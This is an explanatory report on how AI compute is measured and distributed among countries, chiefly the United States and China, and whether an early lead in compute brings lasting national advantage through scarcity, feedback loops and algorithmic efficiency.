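# AI compute and national competitiveness: does an early, secure supply bring lasting advantage?

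## What is national AI compute, and which countries have it?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems, together with the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. Governments increasingly plan for it as they plan for energy. Some officials, think tanks and AI companies argue that a country which secures a large supply early will gain an advantage that latecomers cannot overcome. For this to be true, compute must produce better AI, better AI must produce wealth or military power, and the early lead must last.

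Testing any of these links requires knowing roughly which countries have the compute, but the statistics are limited. The OECD notes in *The geography of AI compute* that countries treat compute as a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is or who can use it. The best estimates come from private researchers, chiefly at Epoch AI. By these estimates, roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about a tenth is in China.

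### Chips, data centres and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which suits this work because it performs many calculations in parallel, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains. The American company Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

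A data centre houses, powers, cools and connects the chips. The industry often describes a site by its power capacity. The total capacity of the world's AI data centres reached 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, which Stanford HAI compares to New York State's peak electricity demand.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so training one of the most capable models (a frontier model) takes thousands of chips wired together in a single cluster. Inference runs the finished model to do work for users. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. A country might therefore have enough chips to serve its population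 but no cluster that can train a frontier model.

Chips differ a great deal in power, so counting them one by one says little. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the rule, which is also Epoch AI's:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's peak operations per second)

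Both speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. For example, developers in France plan a campus with 500,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 H100s, so the campus would come to roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data.

The unit measures a chip's rated top speed. It ignores memory size, how fast data moves in and out of memory, and software quality, and ChinaTalk uses it only for lack of a better measure. Leaving these factors out can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a newer index of capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks), which includes memory and the links between chips. That index grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. For Huawei's chips in particular, the rated speed may not match what users get.

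### Hosted, owned and controlled

"A country's compute" can mean the compute it hosts, owns or controls. Hosted compute is located on its territory. Owned compute belongs to its firms or its state, wherever the machines are. Controlled compute is compute whose use the country can direct, or which it can protect from being cut off.

Oracle's data centre at Batam, in Indonesia, shows how one site can count towards different countries' totals. Oracle is American, and the site's tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The US government has much of the say over who may use such a site. Since November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Earlier that month, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled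 a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. The host country, whichever it was, has no reported role in that decision. Batam therefore adds to Indonesia's total if compute is counted by territory, to America's if it is counted by owner, and probably to China's if it is counted by user. As "controlled" compute, it belongs mostly to the United States, leaving aside what Indonesian law could compel.

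A paper on compute sovereignty from Oxford and Aalto universities distinguishes between the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly separate location from company headquarters across the whole supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory holds only one, while Vietnam's firms hold one and its territory four. They add that neither a headquarters nor a site establishes government control by itself. Britain, for example, hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on in a crisis, according to research that the University of Oxford (2026) describes.

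No one publishes a world table of controlled compute. The available numbers are about location or ownership, and it matters which.

### The newest shares

| Epoch AI estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs data, published October 2026 | Where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Cluster data, May 2025 | Known GPU clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
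| Ownership data, end of 2025 | Chips by the owner's home country | Over 70%, from five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The customs-based estimate on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page is the newest and includes the chips China makes for itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter relaying the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China receives 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because China's chips are weaker on average.

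The table's three estimates of China's share, all from one organisation, range from 5% to 15%, partly because they differ in date and in how the data were collected. The world stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a share from May 2025 is soon out of date, and China's has been falling. The cluster figure covers only the clusters that researchers could find, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same kind of data, treats the Chinese part as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. The cluster figure can still give the highest share because the 15% is a share of known clusters, and counting unrecorded American ones would lower it.

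The ownership figure for China is low mainly because it excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) defines "China" as the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to mainland Chinese customers. The figure doesn't measure the Chinese state's holdings or show where the chips are located, since a company based in one country may install them in another.

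A few private companies own most of America's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Each of the five owned more than all Chinese companies combined. The companies that use this compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies.

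### What smuggling and renting add to China's share

US export controls have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a grey market has developed in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock of AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

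Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market vendors by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

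The agreement is encouraging, but the main weakness is that the researchers had to guess what fraction of diversion is detected. They used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% that relies on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst, building on work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was 452,000.

Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be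 around 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the power use Epoch AI lists for a large cluster of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and fewer if many of the chips were older. The figure is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, though it covers a period that ends most of a year later.

These figures can be used to roughly reconcile the estimates of China's share. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips gives about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's percentages imply a world stock of a little over 20 million at the time, so the addition raises China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, close to the customs estimate. The low and high ends of the smuggling range would put the share at about 7% and 13%.

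Chinese developers also rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk put China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and foreign machines that Chinese firms use remotely. Two of its writers reached that number separately, one by counting chips and the other by working back from what China's AI models need, but they were confident in it only to within a factor of ten. Using a newer model, ChinaTalk estimated that by November 2026 rented compute made up about a fifth of China's supply, and a third of the supply in clusters large enough for frontier training. These corrections still leave China far behind the United States, but they mean that a 5% share greatly understates the compute Chinese developers can use.

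### A ranking that counted plans as machines

Some widely available figures are wrong by far more than this. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's ownership data imply just over 20 million. Yet a ranking on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, credits the United States alone with about 39.6 million, roughly twice the higher of those totals. It also credits the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million, Saudi Arabia with over 7 million and South Korea with about 5.1 million.

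The surplus consists of data centres that were planned but not built. Epoch AI's cluster data include both planned and working projects, with a column for status, and the ranking's totals closely match the planned entries. South Korea's 5.1 million is a single proposed three-gigawatt site. Three planned Saudi entries add up to 7.1 million. Two planned entries in Abu Dhabi account for 22.5 million of the Emirates' total, but one is part of the other, so the same campus is counted twice. The largest planned American entries add up to about 36.6 million, including 20 million for one Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumour and marks "Unlikely".

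Dividing South Korea's compute by its chip count reveals the error. The ranking gives the country just over 20,000 chips, so each would have to equal about 250 H100s, but a GB200 equals only about 2.5. The ranking also puts China, with only 400,000 H100-equivalents, behind India, with 1.2 million, almost all of it from one planned site. Because little information exists on China's planned clusters, the Federal Reserve charts planned capacity separately and leaves China out of that chart. Some of the planned sites have since opened, including SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest AI data centre. A second graphic on Voronoi repeats the error, giving ten countries a combined 79 million H100-equivalents.

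Careful estimates have a smaller version of this problem. Epoch AI builds its world total from chip sales, and it warns in its *AI Chip Sales* documentation that delivered chips can take time to be installed and switched on.

### The countries with almost none

Outside the United States and China the shares are small, and for most countries they round to zero. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first attempt to map how AI compute is distributed across countries. It recorded which of the largest cloud companies' regions had GPUs for hire, and of what kind. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training. "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for inference, so they can run AI models but are poorly placed to develop them. "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI compute.

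ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford count that found AI compute in only 33 countries. Of these, 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware for inference only. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only host in Africa. The researchers counted 132 hubs, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Hub counts don't measure shares of compute, since a hub may hold a few racks or a very large cluster.

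The method also counts only public cloud services. It leaves out university supercomputers and companies' private clusters, so a country in the "desert" may have some AI chips, though probably not many. The study focused on regulation, because a state that hosts compute is probably better placed to impose its rules on AI systems than one that does not. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). In well over a hundred of those countries, anyone using a cloud-based AI service relies on machines in another country.

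## Why is early, secure compute said to bring lasting advantage?

The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win* made an early case for national compute planning. Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier surveyed forty national AI strategies and found that, on average, only 269 of 23,202 words dealt with compute. They compared this to a transport plan that hardly mentions roads, and predicted that compute would be "a crucial driver of the future wealth of nations". Strier was a vice president at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, began telling governments late in 2023 that every country should have its own AI system, trained on domestic data and built on local infrastructure. He called this "sovereign AI", according to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. Newer versions of the case put more weight on how soon a country gets compute.

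### The argument in five steps

No single advocate sets out the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it runs:

1. More compute gives a country better AI.
2. Better AI makes a country richer and militarily stronger.
3. Compute is scarce, and its suppliers can withhold it.
4. An early lead in compute feeds on itself.
5. Therefore, a country that delays falls behind permanently.

The word "permanently" is justified only if early leads reinforce themselves. Otherwise, a country that built late would miss some years of benefit but could then catch up. The argument also assumes, though advocates seldom say so, that whatever AI companies gain, their home or host country gains too, and that rivals can't cheaply copy the AI that the compute produces.

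### What advocates state and what they assume

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the strongest case for the first step in the argument. It calls compute the most important ingredient of AI, and considers talent, data and better algorithms irrelevant without enough of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a more modest reason to concentrate on compute, which is that governments can add it faster than talent or data, and can track and control it because it is physical.

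Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI to drive growth and create new military capabilities soon. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in TRT World's *Dominance to dependence*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The assumption that a company's gains are also a country's is weakest where the company is foreign. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there.

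The claim that suppliers can withhold compute has the firmest evidence. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. In January 2025 the US government capped chip exports to most of the world. It later rescinded the caps, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) regards them as a clear signal that the United States is able and willing to control access. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that if Europe owned a meaningful share of the world's compute, foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off its access to AI models.

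Huang also appeals to independence. IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity* quotes him telling governments in September 2026 that they "can't outsource all of your intelligence". But a government that buys Nvidia's chips to escape a foreign cloud company still depends on a foreign supplier. Basu's (2026) *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* concludes that countries seeking independence may end up more reliant than ever on one American firm.

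Advocates give two main accounts of how an early lead might reinforce itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a commercial loop, in which a developer whose data centres open sooner can train better models. Those models bring in customers and revenue and improve the developer's internal tools, all of which help to produce the next generation of models. Anthropic describes a research loop. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which use compute, so the developer with more compute should also make more algorithmic progress. This effect should grow stronger as AI models do more of the research.

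*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, contains the bluntest warning about delay. CSIS expects whoever builds infrastructure fastest and most reliably to win the AI race, and equates failing to secure energy with surrendering American leadership. It does not explain what would make the loss permanent. OpenAI warned in a submission to the White House's science office that a shortage of compute would hand scientific breakthroughs to countries that can scale faster. According to Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain take the milder view that slower responses risk widening the gaps between countries. Carnegie estimates from a financial model that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million, or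 some 5% of the centre's lifetime value, but one owner's lost income is weak evidence about a country's long-run position.

| Advocate | Compute improves AI | AI brings wealth and power | Compute is scarce and others can withhold it | Early leads feed on themselves | Delay costs a country permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | States | States | States | States | Doesn't claim; calls the US lead fragile |
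| Anthropic | States | States | States | States | Claims a "durable" lead of 12 to 24 months |
| CSIS | Assumes | States | States | Assumes | Implies, by describing a race with a winner |
| Europe 2031 | States | States | States | Doesn't claim | Doesn't claim |
| Huang | Assumes | States | States in part | Doesn't claim | Doesn't claim |

Several of these advocates have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips and, Basu reports, has invested roughly $10 billion in Europe. Basu also reports that governments could shore up demand while another group of Nvidia's customers, the smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips, looks financially shaky. Anthropic sells AI models in competition with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants the US government to restrict. OpenAI helped pay for the CSIS research, which recommends the faster electricity connections that OpenAI needs for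 data centres. The Carnegie researchers sell neither chips nor models, though Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the commerce department was tightening the chip export controls.

### Three claims of different strength

"Compute brings advantage" can mean that compute is useful, that early compute gives a temporary lead, or that early compute gives a lead that latecomers can't close. Advocates often switch between these meanings, but evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

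Huang mostly argues that AI is useful. He says countries need not win in every layer of AI, from energy up to applications, and should use off-the-shelf systems where they can. Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* gives the example of France's economy ministry, where AI agents cut a document search from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million. This is evidence for using AI, but showing that France also gained from having the machines at home would require comparing it with a similar country that rents its AI from abroad. If countries that rent did as well in growth, public services and security as countries that host their own machines, even the weakest case for national compute would fail.

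The claim of a temporary lead, or first-mover advantage, also requires that countries that build early get capabilities, customers or skills some time before others do. It would be weakened if countries with much less compute matched each new capability almost as soon as it appeared. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats American leadership as temporary in this sense, describing a narrow and probably shrinking period in which the United States can shape how AI spreads. Much of the advantage Anthropic hopes for is also a lead in time. In its favourable scenario, the capabilities that American developers release in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030.

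A lasting advantage is a lead that persists or grows after the initial head start has ended. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until a follower can no longer catch up. The claim that early, secure compute brings lasting advantage would be weakened if a late starter narrowed the gap, or if the gap in AI capability stayed level while the gap in compute grew. The claim is harder to confirm, because it is difficult to tell whether followers are unable to close a lead or just haven't done so yet. The best evidence would be a capability gap that kept widening after the follower had begun to invest at the leader's pace.

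The calls for urgency raise a further difficulty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead fragile, and CSIS says that lasting advantage "is not guaranteed". For early action to matter as much as they suggest, a country must be able to lose its lead now but not after some later point. None of the advocates says when that point comes. Anthropic comes closest, as it thinks 2026 will probably turn out to have been the breakaway opportunity for American AI, and that policymakers' decisions that year will determine the outcome. But it gives no date after which the lead would be safe, and it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. Europe 2031 includes an alternative future in which Europe changes course in 2026 and triples its share of the world's compute to 15% by 2031, a substantial recovery by a latecomer.

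Some writers attribute lasting advantage to wide use of AI or to supporting infrastructure rather than to owning compute. In January 2026 the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, published *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026). In the foreword, Blair promises a lasting advantage to those who "move fast to deploy AI across their economies and institutions" and advises leaders to resist the urge to own every model and data centre. By this reasoning, a country could gain the advantage while renting nearly all its compute, and owning data centres full of chips would not be enough if they were used badly. Song and colleagues do want some domestic capacity for health care, public administration and national security, but think governments often overstate how much they need. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, attributes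 lasting advantage to regions that combine clean energy, efficient cooling and fast optical networks. Cruzes, who works for the network equipment maker Ciena but writes in a personal capacity, asserts this without testing whether such regions keep their lead.

### If followers can copy quickly

The case for a lasting lead assumes that copying is hard. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, treat this as an open question in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs. They also ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans) or level off for a long period, and whether China is really racing to build the most advanced AI. With two possible answers each, these three questions give eight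 possible worlds.

In four of these worlds, followers catch up easily. They might steal a model, find ways to train on older hardware, or use distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Investors then hesitate to pay for breakthroughs that rivals will soon have, and countries compete mainly to spread AI through their economies and sell it abroad. In the other four, catching up is slow and expensive. The model may be easy to copy, but the chips, data centres and skilled people behind it are much harder to reproduce.

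Sullivan and Feldman don't assume that catching up is impossible, even when it is hard. They treat a self-reinforcing lead as the extreme case, which might arise if AI began to improve itself. An early lead can still be valuable when copying is easy. A country that arrives second could be vulnerable for a while, and if progress compounds, the first to arrive also starts on the next advance sooner. Quick copying therefore weakens the case for a lasting lead more than the case for a temporary one.

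The lasting-lead and fast-copying views can both explain why Chinese models are close to American ones despite China's much smaller supply of compute. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. It attributes China's closeness to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, and thinks that blocking these routes could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Someone who expects fast copying would reply that the technology already spreads by so many routes that it will keep spreading. The two views lead to different predictions. The US licensing rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese access to data centres abroad. If Washington enforces it and also curbs smuggling and distillation, then by Anthropic's reasoning the gap should widen. If the gap stays the same, the lasting-lead argument loses one of its main supports.

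### Compute and oil

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil in the twentieth century, and to steel and coal in the railway age. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity*, the source of the slogan "Electrons are the new oil", contrasts the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with America's 51. Like oil, compute is an input to much of the economy and to the armed forces, and a few suppliers can cause trouble for everyone else. The Carnegie researchers think a country or bloc that hosts even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain leverage like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

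The OPEC comparison works better in the short run than in the long run. Oil exporters owe their position to geology, whereas companies can build data centres in many places. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), modelled trade in compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. A host that cut off its customers could hurt them while capacity was short, but they could later build or rent elsewhere. The host may also lack the power to cut them off. At Batam in Indonesia, for example, pressure from Washington ended Oracle's deal with Tencent.

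Another difference, which Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions*, is that a country can stockpile petroleum but not AI tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. A country that relies on foreign AI services would feel a cut-off at once, which is a good reason to keep some machines at home. Leicht adds that these would cost more to run in many advanced economies, so a government might have to subsidise their use or require it. An embargo on chips works much more slowly, because installed chips keep running, whereas oil is burned and soon has to be replaced.

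Chips also age, and an early share of the world's compute shrinks unless its owner keeps buying. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a country that held 10% of it and stopped buying would have about 4.5% after one year and 2% after two, even if every chip still worked. The paper forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, when a 10% share would fall only to 8% after a year without buying. If that is right, a share bought in 2031 would shrink more slowly than one bought today, which would weaken the claim that the earliest buyers gain most.

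A company can use a chip on another continent, whereas oil has to be delivered to its user. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. Renting chips lets a latecomer start without owning any, but the latecomer could suddenly lose access.

### Compute and electricity

Huang prefers to compare AI to public utilities. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said every country has electricity and roads and should have AI as part of its infrastructure too. Compute resembles electricity in that almost any industry can use it and suppliers have to produce it at the moment of use. But electricity usually comes from the same country or a neighbour, while AI services can come from much further away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the delay from distance doesn't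 matter for most AI uses today, though it may for self-driving cars and industrial robots.

The comparison with electricity gives little support to the claim that a lead in AI can't be closed. If every country can and should have AI, as with electricity, then having it first can't give a country exclusive use of it. LatestLY's *Jensen Huang on AI* also reports Huang's view that freely available models now make it feasible for countries to build their own AI instead of importing it. That would benefit latecomers and also Nvidia, which could sell them the chips.

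Electrical infrastructure also lasts far longer than chips. CSIS puts the useful life of nuclear plants and transmission lines at 80 years or more. A site with a strong grid connection can house successive generations of chips, so an early start on power supply might help a country for much longer than an early purchase of chips.

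## Does more compute give a country better AI?

More compute gives a country better AI, but with diminishing returns, because each equal gain in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. According to estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones and are about seven months ahead. Chinese developers would probably be further behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Test scores also leave out much of what the extra compute does.

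### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving equations, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most experiments are smaller training runs that researchers use to test methods and data before committing to a large run.

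OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development had a larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments, not to the final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Its estimates for five of the largest developers cover all three uses:

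| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The final training run can take surprisingly little of a developer's compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that in practice,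 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 H100s three months. Anthropic's entire stock of compute at the end of 2025 could have done the work in about two and a half days.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. Even so, many countries and companies could afford the chips for a run of this size. They would find it harder to learn how to train a frontier model with so few operations, which developers learn largely through experiments.

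A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much any one developer can use. The five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned more AI compute than any other company, but about half went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show. China's supply of Huawei chips is spread across dozens of developers, which makes it harder for any of them to build a frontier cluster.

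The developer with the most compute doesn't always have the best model. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that it was behind Anthropic in agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little supervision). This is weak evidence because the estimated ranges for the two companies' compute overlap, but differences of this size don't seem to determine who leads.

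### Effective compute

Better methods can do the work of more chips. Researchers combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. A new method that halves the compute required has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The best recent estimate of how fast efficiency improves comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

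capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The rise in b was then tracked among frontier models. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The three families gave quite different values of k, so the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

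Suppose a leader has 100 units of physical compute and a follower has 10, both use the same methods, and neither buys more chips. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the follower's rises to 60 after one year and reaches 100 after about 15 months. The follower can then train a model as good as the leader's original one, but the leader's effective compute has risen to 1,000, so the leader is still ten times ahead. At the top of the range, fiftyfold a year, the follower would reach the leader's old level in only seven months, but the leader would still be ten times ahead.

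The delay gets shorter if both sides also add chips at the same rate. Ho and colleagues find that frontier models gain about 0.55 points a year on their capability scale from more chips and better methods combined. With their central value of k, a tenfold gap in compute produces a gap of about 0.39 points, or a little over eight months of progress at that pace. A lead can therefore look small when measured in months because the whole field is improving quickly.

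*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two consequences of rising efficiency, adapting earlier work on data efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model. The largest spenders benefit too, so they keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

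They also describe conditions that change the result. Followers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment hardly improved them. When AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a small edge can bring most of the reward. How much a country loses by arriving late therefore depends on what it uses AI for. A ministry that wants AI to sort its correspondence can wait for the price to fall, but a cyber-defence agency can't wait if its attackers have newer models.

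Leaders can also widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their methods secret. In the worked example, the follower learns every new method immediately. If it learned them six months late, it would fall a further six months behind.

### Are better methods a substitute for chips?

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Part of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the pretrained model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and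 o3.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts more weight on pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model, and then drawing out the abilities the model has acquired. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Over the same period, the models developed powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But these figures don't separate the effect of a larger computer from that of better pretraining methods.

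Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that frontier models gain each year, or slightly more than half. Their range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the true share could be from a fifth to nine-tenths. Kaplan has data that outsiders lack, but mainly about Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also attributes much of the recent gain to algorithms and says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic's experience may overstate what others can do with the same chips.

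Anthropic's statements are hard to reconcile fully. Its May 2026 policy paper attributed most past capability gains to simply using more compute. Kaplan's claim is about recent years, so they could both be true, but the policy paper argued for restricting China's chips, so Anthropic had reason to stress their importance. The two documents agree that finding better methods also takes compute, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

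Good methods might also work better for those with more chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece, by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 in total. They estimate that the ones they couldn't test cut it by less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

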